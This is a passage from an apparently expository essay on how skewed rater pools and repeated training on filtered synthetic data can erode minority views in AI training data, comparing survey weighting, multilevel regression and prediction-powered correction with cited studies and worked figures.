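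In their model, the developer generates a batch of candidates in each round, keeps the fraction $\alpha$ that score highest, and adds these to the accumulated data. The score is highest at a fixed target $u^*$ and falls away around it. The target could be the typical example in an unrepresentative reference set. The proof assumes that the data is normally distributed and that the loop starts close to the target and stays close. The mean then converges to the target, and the total variance, written as the trace of the covariance matrix, goes to zero at a power-law rate:

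$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t) = O\big(t^{-\psi}\big), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

The key step is showing that the expected total variance in round $t$ is at most $1 - \psi/t$ times its value in the previous round. Without selection, the fractional loss in round $t$ was only $1/(nt^2)$. Losses of $\psi/t$ add up without limit, so the expected variance falls toward zero. The bound doesn't depend on the batch size $n$, so generating more data in each round doesn't prevent this.

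The exponent $\psi$ depends on how strict the filter is. In one dimension, with the target at the mean, it is 1 minus the variance of the selected points, where the candidates have a variance of 1:

| Share of candidates kept | $\psi$ | Each tenfold increase in rounds divides the variance by |
|---|---|---|
| Closest 90% | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Closest 50% | 0.86 | 7.2 |
| Closest 5% | 1.00 | 10 |

If the target lies far out in the tail, the selected points are far from the current mean and can widen the spread at first. The theorem doesn't cover that phase because of its assumption about the starting point.

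Under the theorem's assumptions, the human data can also shrink as a share of the total, falling to 1% after 99 synthetic batches of the same size. If a developer held the human share at 20%, the variance could not fall below a fifth of its original value, however skewed the filter. Protection therefore depends on how much of the dataset is human data, so keeping the old files isn't enough.

Qiao and colleagues also ran simulations, several with distributions that the theorem doesn't cover. The table shows how much of the original spread remained after 200 rounds with batches of 300.

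| Distribution | Adding data | Adding selected data | Replacing data | Replacing with selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with unequal spread by direction | 96% | 7% | 42% | 0% |
| Clusters of equal size | 102% | 7% | 58% | 0% |
| Clusters of unequal size | 103% | 14% | 64% | 0% |
| Laplace (more extreme values) | 98% | 2% | 223% | 0% |

The smallest of the unequal clusters is the closest thing here to a minority view. When data accumulated without selection, this cluster ended with 21% to 28% of the weight, depending on the batch size. When data accumulated with selection, it ended with 16% or 17%, so it shrank far less than the overall spread did. When selected data replaced the old data, the cluster vanished at two batch sizes and kept about 1% of the weight at the third.

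Results with real data were less uniform. Qiao and colleagues trained image generators for ten rounds, filtering each round's images against skewed reference sets. They measured recall, the share of the real images' variety that the generated images cover. On a dataset of objects and animals, three standard filters gave recalls of 0.35 to 0.47, while choosing images at random gave 0.48. On a dataset of faces, the same filters gave 0.46 to 0.51, well above the 0.28 from random choice. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a skewed reference set preserves their basic features.

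They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on news articles and filtered its synthetic text by word overlap with technology articles only. The model then did worse on other topics than one trained on randomly chosen synthetic text. The drop came early and persisted. This is one small test, and it concerns topics, not opinions.

### When raters do the screening

A rater pool can also act as a skewed filter. Developers often generate many responses with a model and train on the ones that raters or a reward model score highly. Suppose the raters come from the population that is 80% group A and 20% group B, and a generator starts out expressing group B's view in 20% of its responses. Each response goes to one rater, chosen at random. Raters keep half of the responses that express their own group's view and 5% of those that express the other group's. The developer trains the next generator only on the responses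 that raters keep.

A pool with 98% A raters keeps 49.1% of the responses that express A's view and 5.9% of those that express B's. The table shows how the share of responses that express B's view changes, ignoring sampling error.

| Who decides | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of 98% A and 2% B | 20% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Pool of 80% A and 20% B | 20% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
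| Each group fills places in proportion to its population | 20% | 16.2% | 14.7% | 14.0% |

Weighting the skewed pool to match the population would give the same result as the 80/20 pool. This weighting slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because group A still has most of the say over every response. Adding the selected responses to the original data also slows the decline, but with the 98/2 pool, B's share would still fall to about 2.7% after ten rounds if each batch were as large as the original dataset.

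Reserving places for each group stops the decline here, and B's share settles at about 13%. But this works only because the raters strongly prefer their own group's view. If they favoured it by less than four to one, group A's choices would outweigh group B's, and B's view would eventually disappear.

Published theory supports this. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a training loop that uses only synthetic samples chosen by people. The average reward rises to its maximum, and the variation in reward disappears. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, replace the single reward with several. They prove that, under certain conditions, the loop settles on a stable distribution that gives some probability to each of the competing favourites. This distribution is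 a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that maximises the weighted product of the parties' gains.

Qiao and colleagues tested a practical version on images. They split the real data among ten parties, giving each a skewed sample, and used each party's data to score every synthetic image. Their program then chose a set that scored well across the parties, giving less credit for each additional image that suited a party the set already matched well. On the objects and animals, recall rose to 0.58. They caution that if most of the parties share a bias, the method will enforce it.

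A filter can also prevent collapse if its reference is accurate. Han and colleagues train one to pull the estimates back towards the true values, and prove that the error shrinks to zero. But the filter is trained on examples already labelled as good or bad, so it needs an accurate reference, which a skewed rater pool can't supply. Their proof also assumes that sampling error fades over time, which requires the sample size to keep growing, however slowly.

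All of this concerns a single model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) notes that much less is known about several models training on one another's output, which is closer to what happens when synthetic text spreads across the web.

### The fairness collapse experiment

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether repeatedly training a language model on its own output strengthens stereotypes, and whether it does so before other signs of collapse appear. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating the cycle for five rounds. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so nearly half of the text was still human-written. In the few-shot version, it wrote whole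 biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies and had it choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. With $a_{c,m}$ and $a_{c,f}$ for its accuracy on men and women in profession $c$, in percent, the gender gap is

$$G = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}\big(a_{c,m} - a_{c,f}\big)^2}$$

The researchers also tracked scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. As a control, they kept training another copy of the model on the human biographies. The table compares the control with the synthetic rounds at equal amounts of training.

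| Round | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot | Gap, human text only | MMLU, seeded | MMLU, few-shot | MMLU, human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 42.14 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 12.57 | 41.97 | 40.55 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 11.31 | 39.54 | 38.80 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 12.44 | 35.54 | 29.23 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 12.57 | 33.82 | 26.85 | 34.57 |
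| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | – | 32.08 | 24.63 | – |

The gap rose from 13.18 to 20.37 by the fourth seeded round, while it stayed between 11 and 13 in the control. Repeated training alone therefore does not explain the change, and the synthetic text seems to have widened the gap. Most of the growth came from existing stereotypes becoming stronger. After round 0, the model recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male ones, and by the fifth seeded round the difference was 43 points. For attorneys, the advantage for men grew from 21 points to 49.

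Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear and could therefore serve as an early warning. The first round fits this well, since the gap in the seeded version grew by 2.7 points while MMLU fell by only 0.2. But over the next two rounds the gap barely changed while MMLU fell another 6 points, and the largest increase in the gap came after that.

MMLU is also a poor sign of collapse here, because it fell almost as far in the control, which was trained only on human text. After the same amount of training, the control scored 34.57 and the seeded model 33.82. Nearly all of the seeded model's decline must come from training a small model on nothing but biographies.

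Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, fell in the seeded version from 16.07 to 10.55. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still worked well, but they measured it on each round's own training data, and more uniform text is easier to predict. Collapse would therefore also lower perplexity, although perplexity fell in the control as well.

The few-shot results fit the claim least. The gap peaked in the second round and then shrank almost to where it began, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. The model was also getting worse at identifying professions, and a model that fails on everyone shows a smaller gap, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have thought the problem was going away.

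A variant that started training afresh each round and carried over only the synthetic text supports the claim better. The gap ended at about 18 in the seeded version and 19 in the few-shot version, while MMLU fell by only 3 to 5 points. Results for single professions were still erratic. In the seeded version, the advantage for female nurses was 27, 15, 8, 49 and 12 points over the five rounds. The published figures have no margins of error, so the small differences between rounds may be due to chance.

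Other measures of bias moved in different directions. One score for gender stereotypes doubled over the five seeded rounds, from 0.51 to 1.02. On another test, the share of sentence pairs in which the model favoured the stereotypical sentence was slightly lower at the end (55.6%) than at the start (57.8%).

The experiment measures how strongly a model links gender with occupation, not anyone's opinions, so it can't show that a loop would remove a religious minority's views. It does suggest that associations already in the data can strengthen over several rounds, as they can in a single round through bias inheritance.

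### Communities with little human text

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that collapse most threatens low-resource communities, meaning those with little text online or little money for data and computing. Rare languages, dialects and opinions are in the tails of the training data, which repeated training on synthetic data erodes first. It also takes less synthetic text to outnumber a small body of human text. If two languages each gain a million synthetic pages, the text of a language with 9 million human pages becomes 10% synthetic, while that of a language with 100,000 becomes 91% synthetic.

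Such communities may also have the strongest reasons to use synthetic text, because human data is expensive and their share of the web will shrink if they add nothing while others publish more. Jarvis and colleagues worry that communities will feel pushed to "poison their data" to stay visible. Automatic filters could further reduce their visibility by removing unusual but genuine writing. One widely used web corpus, for example, excluded any page containing a word from a list of about 400, which also removed text in which minorities had reclaimed slurs.

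Synthetic text can also make additional data less useful. In a theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues cite, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. These results concern accuracy, not the loss of rare views, but the effect would do the most harm where collecting more real data is unaffordable.

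There is little direct evidence. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2, an old and mainly English model, to score sentences in several languages, then added sentences it had generated. The scores for all the languages shifted and began to overlap, which the researchers read as a sign of homogenisation. But the scores for Swedish and Polish shifted most, and neither is an obvious low-resource language. The researchers call the result preliminary.

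The main reply is that, in practice, developers don't replace human data with synthetic data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping human data in the corpus as the standard protection, and the mathematics of accumulating data supports it. Jarvis and colleagues discuss an earlier position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the most dramatic results come from unrealistic training loops and that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people could train trillions of models before noticing any collapse. Jarvis and colleagues answer that this estimate assumes plentiful data, which many communities lack. They also accept that models might stabilise with enough real data, and that unequal resources might cause much of the harm they attribute to collapse.

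The reply is convincing for a corpus as a whole, but not necessarily for each group within it. A corpus can be 90% human while nearly all its text in one language, or representing one religious minority, is synthetic. Text written by other people does little to protect that group's views. A developer would need to track the share of human text for each group and check that filters aren't discarding what the group's own members wrote.

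Survey-grounded generation is better at preserving minority views because a developer can return to the recorded answers for every new dataset. If 2 of 100 respondents hold a rare view, their answers will still be available for the tenth dataset, even if the models trained on the first nine no longer express that view. This protection is lost if the developer saves money by having the latest model write the next dataset from what it learned about the group in training, without using the survey answers.

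## Comparing weighting with synthetic data, and combining them

Weighting leaves noisy estimates for groups with few raters, while synthetic answers are plentiful but can be biased. No study appears to have tried both methods on the same preference data and compared the trained models. The closest evidence comes from surveys, ratings of text and medical images.

### How much bias synthetic answers can have

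In the pool of 980 raters from group A and 20 from group B, 30% of the B raters approve of the response. If they are typical of group B, the expected squared error of their average is $p(1-p)/n$. A very large set of synthetic answers has almost no random error, so its squared error is just the square of its bias $b$. Synthetic answers are therefore more accurate when

$$|b| < \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

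| Raters from group B | Synthetic answers win if their bias is below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points |

The uncorrected Korean panels, with average errors of 15 to 18 points per cell, would usually lose to 20 real raters.

Group B makes up a fifth of the population, so errors in the estimate for B shrink to a fifth of their size in the overall estimate. Weighting gives a typical overall error of 2.4 points. Replacing the B raters with synthetic answers would give 1.5 points if the bias were 5 points and 4.2 if it were 20. All of these errors are smaller than the 7.3 points from leaving the pool uncorrected, which is high because most of group B's share goes to group A.

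### Why 20 raters cannot reveal the bias

Comparing the synthetic answers with those of the 20 raters is an unreliable way to decide whether to keep the generator, because the measured gap has the same standard error of 10 points. An unbiased generator would show a gap of more than 10 points about a third of the time, and one with a bias of 15 points would show a gap of less than 10 points about 30% of the time. If the generator gives 40% and the raters 30%, the bias could plausibly be anywhere from −10 to 30 points.

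Recruiting more raters doesn't resolve this, because the threshold falls as fast as the uncertainty. With 200 raters, the developer needs to know whether the bias is below 3 points, and the measured gap has a standard error of 3 points.

Comparing answers to many questions does help. If $d$ is the measured gap on a question, then

$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

With 20 raters and approval rates near 30%, the average squared gap would be about 105 from sampling error alone, and about 205 if the generator were also typically off by 10 points. A hundred questions would be enough to tell these two cases apart if people's answers to different questions were unrelated, but in practice the developer would need more. The developer would then know whether the generator is good enough in general, but not which questions it gets wrong.

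### A direct comparison on survey data

Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, came closest to a direct comparison. Kim drew samples of 50 to 800 people from the Korean media survey, 200 at each size, and used ten methods to estimate how many people in each of 14 sex and age groups used services such as messaging apps. Kim fixed the methods and most of the comparisons in advance.

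Multilevel regression did best among the methods that used only the sampled people. Its average error fell from 8.8 points with 50 people to 3.0 with 800, while the error of simple group averages fell from 13.0 to 4.7. With 100 people, it was as accurate as simple group averages with about 384 people.

As in Kim and Cho's study, a synthetic panel corrected with the same real answers was useful only in small samples. With 50 people, it was as accurate as simple averages from about 175 people, and roughly as accurate as multilevel regression. With 800 people, it was only as accurate as simple averages from about 320.

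Raking came within 0.05 points of the simple averages throughout. Kim scored the groups separately, so raking could have little effect, since it mainly changes how much each group counts towards a total. The result therefore favours multilevel regression over synthetic answers for learning what a small group thinks, but it provides little evidence about weighting as a way to balance groups whose views are already well measured.

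### Comparisons that trained a model

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, trained a model to predict how individual raters judge texts, using human ratings and synthetic ones written by language models playing personas. One version combined synthetic data with weighting by giving synthetic ratings more weight if they represented rare groups and closely matched human ratings. Other versions weighted all ratings equally, or trained on the synthetic ratings first and the human ones afterwards.

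No version did best on every task. Synthetic ratings helped with offensive comments and unsafe chatbot conversations, made little difference for the politeness of emails, and did not help with doctors' communication. The researchers link this to how much raters disagree, but the generator's accuracy also fits the pattern. Their best generator predicted ratings better than the dataset's average did for offensiveness and safety, and worse for politeness and doctors' communication. A developer could make the same comparison before adding synthetic data. The experiment did not test reweighting the real ratings alone.

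In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) compared rebalanced real data with synthetic data for training classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest scans. They scored each classifier in ten groups defined by sex and age, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Average score | Worst group |
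|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 balanced synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 balanced synthetic, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Mixing the synthetic images with only 500 real ones made the classifier worse. Training on the synthetic images first and finishing with real ones avoided this problem.

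The comparison overstates the case for synthetic data. The generator had learned from 62,829 real images that the classifiers using only real data never trained on, and the researchers appear to have tested the classifiers on those same images. They also created the balanced subset by discarding real images instead of weighting them. A generator of opinions has no fixed target comparable to a scan's correct diagnosis.

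The available comparisons on preference data, such as the one between PLURAL and Community Alignment, are between sources of labels. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) trained models on preferences labelled by people or by GPT. Human labels more consistently preserved the models' accuracy at simulating national values, but neither kind of label reliably made that accuracy more equal between countries.

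### When a group has no raters

If a group is absent from the pool, there are no answers to weight and none to check synthetic answers against. Leaving out a group that makes up 2% of the population can change the overall approval rate by at most 2 percentage points, but the group's own approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) distinguishes augmented data, which extends a collected dataset, from simulated data, which rests almost entirely on background assumptions. Synthetic answers for an empty cell are close to simulated data, even if the rest of the dataset is real.

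Kim tested the alternatives by hiding each of the 14 groups in turn. The table gives the average error for the hidden group when the methods used data from 50 real people from the other groups.

| Estimate for the hidden group | Average error |
|---|---|
| EXAONE's synthetic answers, uncorrected | 14.4 points |
| Multilevel regression | 11.1 points |
| Multilevel regression with a more detailed age pattern | 9.9 points |
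| EXAONE's synthetic answers, corrected using the other groups | 9.5 points |
| Multilevel regression that also uses Gemini's synthetic answers | 8.3 points |

With 800 real people, multilevel regression improved to 4.6 points, and the version with Gemini's answers improved to about 3.7. The uncorrected synthetic answers stayed at 14.4 points.

The most accurate method puts the synthetic rate inside the regression:

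$$\operatorname{logit}(p_c) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{sex}_c + u_{\text{age}(c)} + \gamma\,(s_c - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_c$ is the synthetic rate for group $c$ on the logit scale, and $\bar{s}$ is its average over the groups. The regression estimates $\gamma$ from groups with real answers. The synthetic rates can still help if they are all too high but rank the groups correctly. If they are uninformative, $\gamma$ stays near zero. This version needs testing on other data because Kim built it after seeing the main results, and EXAONE's answers helped much less than Gemini's.

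The test was also easier than many real cases. When Kim hid women in their sixties, the data still included men in their sixties. A missing religious minority may have no similar group in the data, which would leave both the regression and the correction with little relevant information. The persona collection can also lack the missing group. The Korean collection had no one under 19, and the answers of its 19-year-old "teenagers" were about 7 points from those of real 19-year-olds and 12 points from those of teenagers in general.

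The previous year's survey of 9,699 people matched the best of these results. Its answers were off by 3.7 points on average, including for the hidden groups. A developer with an empty cell should therefore look for recorded answers before using a model to predict the missing ones.

The other remedy is to recruit people from the missing group, and a small number may be enough. On a question with 30% approval, 20 typical members of the group would give an average error of about 8 points, matching the best method in the table. About 100 would match the accuracy that method reaches with 800 people from other groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation project that recruits people by demographic group in the US and the UK, then uses post-stratification to correct the remaining imbalance. But online platforms can't reach everyone. *Reflections and New Directions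 for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) credits PRISM with recruiting in 33 under-represented countries, but PRISM has almost no one from India or China.

### Correcting synthetic answers with real ones

If a group has at least some raters, their answers can correct the synthetic ones. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. The generator predicts the answers of $N$ people who match the target population, for instance from a census file, and also predicts the answer of every real rater. With $f$ for a prediction, $y$ for a real answer and $w$ for a survey weight, the estimate is

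$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - f_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the generator predicts 50% approval among 10,000 members of group B and 45% among the 20 raters from that group. If only 30% of those raters actually approve, the predictions for them were 15 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the group is 50 − 15 = 35%.

The weights matter when the estimate covers both groups. If the predictions are 5 points too high for A and 15 points too low for B, the right correction for the population is −1 point. Without weights, the 980 A raters count for too much and the correction is −4.6 points.

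To find the gain in precision, take one group with equal weights and multiply every prediction by a tuning factor $\lambda$. Let $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the answers and predictions, and $r$ the correlation between them. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\lambda^2 \sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

With unlimited synthetic answers, the first term vanishes. The rest is smallest at $\lambda = r\,\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, where it equals $\sigma_y^2(1-r^2)/n$. Real answers alone have a variance of $\sigma_y^2/n$, so

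$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

| Correlation $r$ | What 20 raters are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 105 |

A generator with a correlation of 0.5, which would be good for questions about values, therefore improves the estimate about as much as seven extra raters would. In practice the gain is slightly smaller, because the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same 20 people. For normally distributed answers, estimating $\lambda$ adds about 6% to the variance, so a generator with a correlation below about 0.24 brings no gain.

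The correlation also has to hold within the group. If the generator is told only that people belong to group B, it has no basis for predicting who will approve, so $r$ is zero and 20 raters are still worth 20. To do better, it needs other information about each rater, such as their answers to earlier questions, and the same information about a large sample of the group.

### Tests with language-model answers

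In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this on three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They generated answers in four ways, two based on prompts and two on fine-tuning, and used 100 real answers for the correction. The table gives the range across the four methods, averaged over the questions. Errors are percentages of the true value.

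| Estimate | Error | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers only | 35% to 86% | – |
| Corrected, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 | 7% to 19% | −32% to −43% |
| Corrected, with $\lambda$ tuned | 3% to 5% | +1% to +7% |

The correction removed most of the bias, but the synthetic answers added very little to the 100 real ones. The largest gain for any question was 14%. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 made the estimates less precise than using the real answers alone. If predictions vary as much as real answers do, this choice multiplies the variance by $2(1-r)$, so it helps only when $r$ is above 0.5. At an $r$ of 0.2, 100 real answers would be worth only about 62, which is close to the losses in the table. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a developer with a fixed number of real answers should use most of them for the correction rather than for fine-tuning the generator.

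*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) found similar gains in a larger test, which applied the weighted estimator to 83 questions from two American surveys, with census data on more than 3 million people. The best language models increased the effective sample size by 2.6% for health questions and 2.8% for opinion questions. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier waves of the surveys increased it by 12.2% and 7.5%. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) also finds that conventional models predict individuals better than language models do. Language models are more useful for new questions. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people.

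An overall correction can harm groups it was supposed to help. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, note that in Krsteski and colleagues' experiments, correcting the population's average increased the bias for women by 58.5% while reducing it for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7%. For example, if predictions are 20 points too high for men and accurate for women, subtracting the average gap of 10 points makes the estimate for women 10 points too low. Each group therefore needs its own correction, which requires its own raters.

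Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine weighting with synthetic ratings to correct human ratings of AI responses that come from a skewed pool of raters. They train a model to predict human ratings, using a language model's persona ratings as one of the inputs. They then correct the average prediction using the weighted gaps between real and predicted ratings. The weights account for who is in the pool and who finishes the task. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right, so statisticians call it doubly robust.

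In tests partly based on PRISM, this estimator was less biased than persona ratings alone, human ratings alone, or prediction-powered inference without weights. But the researchers set the quality of the personas and the skew of the pool themselves, so the tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold but don't measure how good real personas are.

One of those assumptions, which ordinary weighting shares, is that raters resemble other people with the same attributes. In Tigre and Souto's simulations, a similar estimator had little bias when either of its parts was right. But when people's decision to respond depended on their answer, its 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. For example, suppose 80% of group B approve but only 30% of the 20 raters do. Even if the generator correctly predicted 80%, the correction would lower the estimate to 30%.

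### From an average to a trained model

Wei and Zhu show that the same correction works for any quantity defined by an average, including the coefficients of a regression. In principle it also works for a training loss. The generator labels a large set of synthetic pairs, and also relabels the pairs that real raters judged. With $\ell$ for the DPO loss on a pair, the corrected loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}[\ell] + \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\big(\ell_i^{\text{rater}} - \lambda\,\ell_i^{\text{generator}}\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

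For a fixed model, this is on average the loss that representative human labels would give, as long as the synthetic pairs resemble the pairs that raters judged. DeDPO applies a similar idea to image generators.

The gain of $1/(1-r^2)$ doesn't apply to a language model, because it is for one average with one best value of $\lambda$, and a language model has billions of parameters. Even for regression coefficients, Wei and Zhu found that the gains were usually smaller and less uniform than for averages.

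Subtracting a loss also creates a new problem. Let $m$ be the model's margin in favour of the response that the rater chose. If the generator chose the other response and $\lambda$ is 1, the correction for that pair is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) - \log(1+e^{m}) = -m$$

This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a model that can memorise the pairs of 20 heavily weighted raters could keep lowering it by becoming more extreme on those pairs. To prevent this, the developer would need to stop training early or penalise large margins.

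A simpler approach is to correct the averages before training. In the example above, the developer would estimate that 35% of group B approve, then adjust the synthetic pairs so that 35% of them favour the response instead of 50%. The statistical guarantee would still cover the share, but not the arguments in the synthetic text. None of the studies described here tested this approach.

### Choosing a repair

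| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Every group has a few hundred typical raters | Weighting, since a generator's bias would have to be below about 3 points |
| Some groups have only 20 to 100 raters, but similar groups are well covered | Multilevel regression to estimate views, and trimmed weights in training |
| Every group has some typical raters, and the generator predicts differences between members of the same group | The combined estimator |
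| A group has no raters, but a good survey includes it | Synthetic data built from the survey answers |
| A group has no raters and no survey covers it, or its raters are probably untypical | New recruitment |

Synthetic answers are so cheap to generate that their cost rarely determines which method to use. Kim and Cho paid about $25 for Gemini's answers on behalf of 8,000 personas. Real raters are scarcer, and a developer who plans to combine their answers with synthetic ones should recruit most heavily where the gap between real and synthetic answers varies most from person to person. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that a generator's raw accuracy is a poor guide to where that is. A handful of raters is enough to correct ratings that are always exactly one point too high, but it takes many more to correct ratings that are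 right on average and wrong about most individuals.

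## Auditing whom the data represents

Reweighting and synthetic data both require a developer to choose a target population, and census data can't settle that choice. The candidates include a product's users, a country's citizens, everyone the system affects, and experts on the question.

The choice of population can change the answer even when the developer knows every group's opinion. Suppose 40% of people under 35 and 70% of older people prefer the family-duty response to the promotion question. If people under 35 make up 60% of a chatbot's users but 30% of adults, then 52% of users and 61% of adults prefer that response. Sometimes the users are the wrong people to ask. For example, recruiters use a tool that screens job applicants, but its decisions affect the applicants.

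### What raters are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne argues that the right pool of raters depends on what they contribute. One possibility is extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". They tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Proportional representation has no purpose under extension, since people who think like the designers will imitate them best. The exception is when designers want the model to follow a community's standards and therefore need raters who know or share those standards.

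Raters can also supply evidence. For a factual question, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the developer needs raters who are likely to be right. If 101 raters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, even if the pool matches the census. Coyne still sees a reason for diversity, because people in a particular situation may notice harms that outsiders miss. This supports including many kinds of people, but not necessarily in proportion to their share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply one rater in a proportional pool of 100, and one person may not notice many of those harms.

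If the evidence concerns what a community believes, the pool of raters works like an opinion poll, and proportional representation is the natural default. The main argument against it is that a few people with an unusually good sense of public opinion might do as well as a sample. The developer should also keep the split between raters, such as 62% to 38%, because a majority vote would discard the distribution of opinion that the poll measures.

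Finally, raters can hold authority, like members of a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers. Nobody elected them, so Coyne thinks their claim to authority depends largely on random or representative selection. The case for proportional representation is strongest here, though a small minority could still lose every vote, which is a reason to give it extra influence. Giving raters authority also spreads responsibility, so a company could present its model as the public's choice while still controlling the questions, the instructions and who is in the pool.

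Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of judgement. The first three columns below follow Coyne's examples, and the last adds what each implies for the pool.

| Question | Raters' role | Whom to recruit | Proportional representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Unnecessary |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Unnecessary |
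| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community standards | A sample of the community | Yes |
| Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | A random, representative panel | Yes, perhaps with extra influence for minorities |

The last example is debatable because Joe Biden won that election, and a representative panel could vote for a model that declines to state that fact. Coyne accepts the result as fact but treats refusing to answer as a question of democratic legitimacy. Someone who cares more about accuracy would move the question up two rows.

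The raters' role also affects which corrections make sense. Coyne allows for weighting by group when raters supply evidence or hold authority. Synthetic answers can serve as evidence about a group's opinions, and their value depends on their accuracy. But if raters have authority because of who they are, a model that generates answers lacks that authority, even if it predicts a group's answers perfectly.

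If a developer recruits a representative panel and then removes the members who disagree with the designers or with each other, the panel is no longer representative. An auditor should therefore check who left the panel and why, as well as who remains.

### Measuring the composition

Once the developer has chosen a target, the simplest check compares the data's shares with the population's, one attribute at a time. Every attribute can match while the cells do not:

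| | Population, degree | Population, no degree | Data, degree | Data, no degree | Total in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 50 and over | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| *Total* | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The data has the right number of older people and graduates, but twice as many older graduates as it should. The largest cell error is 10 percentage points. The total variation distance, half the sum of the four errors, is 20 points.

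That distance limits how far the wrong mix can distort an opinion. With $p_c$ and $q_c$ for cell $c$'s share of the population and of the data, and $m_c$ for the share of the cell that holds a view,

$$\Big|\sum_c q_c m_c - \sum_c p_c m_c\Big| \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q_c - p_c|$$

The actual error is usually much smaller than the limit. Suppose 20% of younger graduates, 50% of other younger people and 60% of all older people prefer the family-duty response. The population figure is then 46% and the data gives 49%. If education made the same difference at both ages, matching the totals would eliminate the error. The limit also assumes that people in the data think like others in their cell.

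The distance can be small even when a small group is missing entirely. If a dataset has nobody from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population but represents every other group in proportion, its distance is only 0.5 points. An audit should therefore list the empty cells and report each cell's share of the data divided by its share of the population. It should also count people as well as preference pairs and, for weighted data, give each group's effective sample size.

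Chance alone produces some distance, especially when there are many cells. For a random sample of $n$ people, the expected distance is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c \sqrt{\frac{2\,p_c(1-p_c)}{\pi n}}$$

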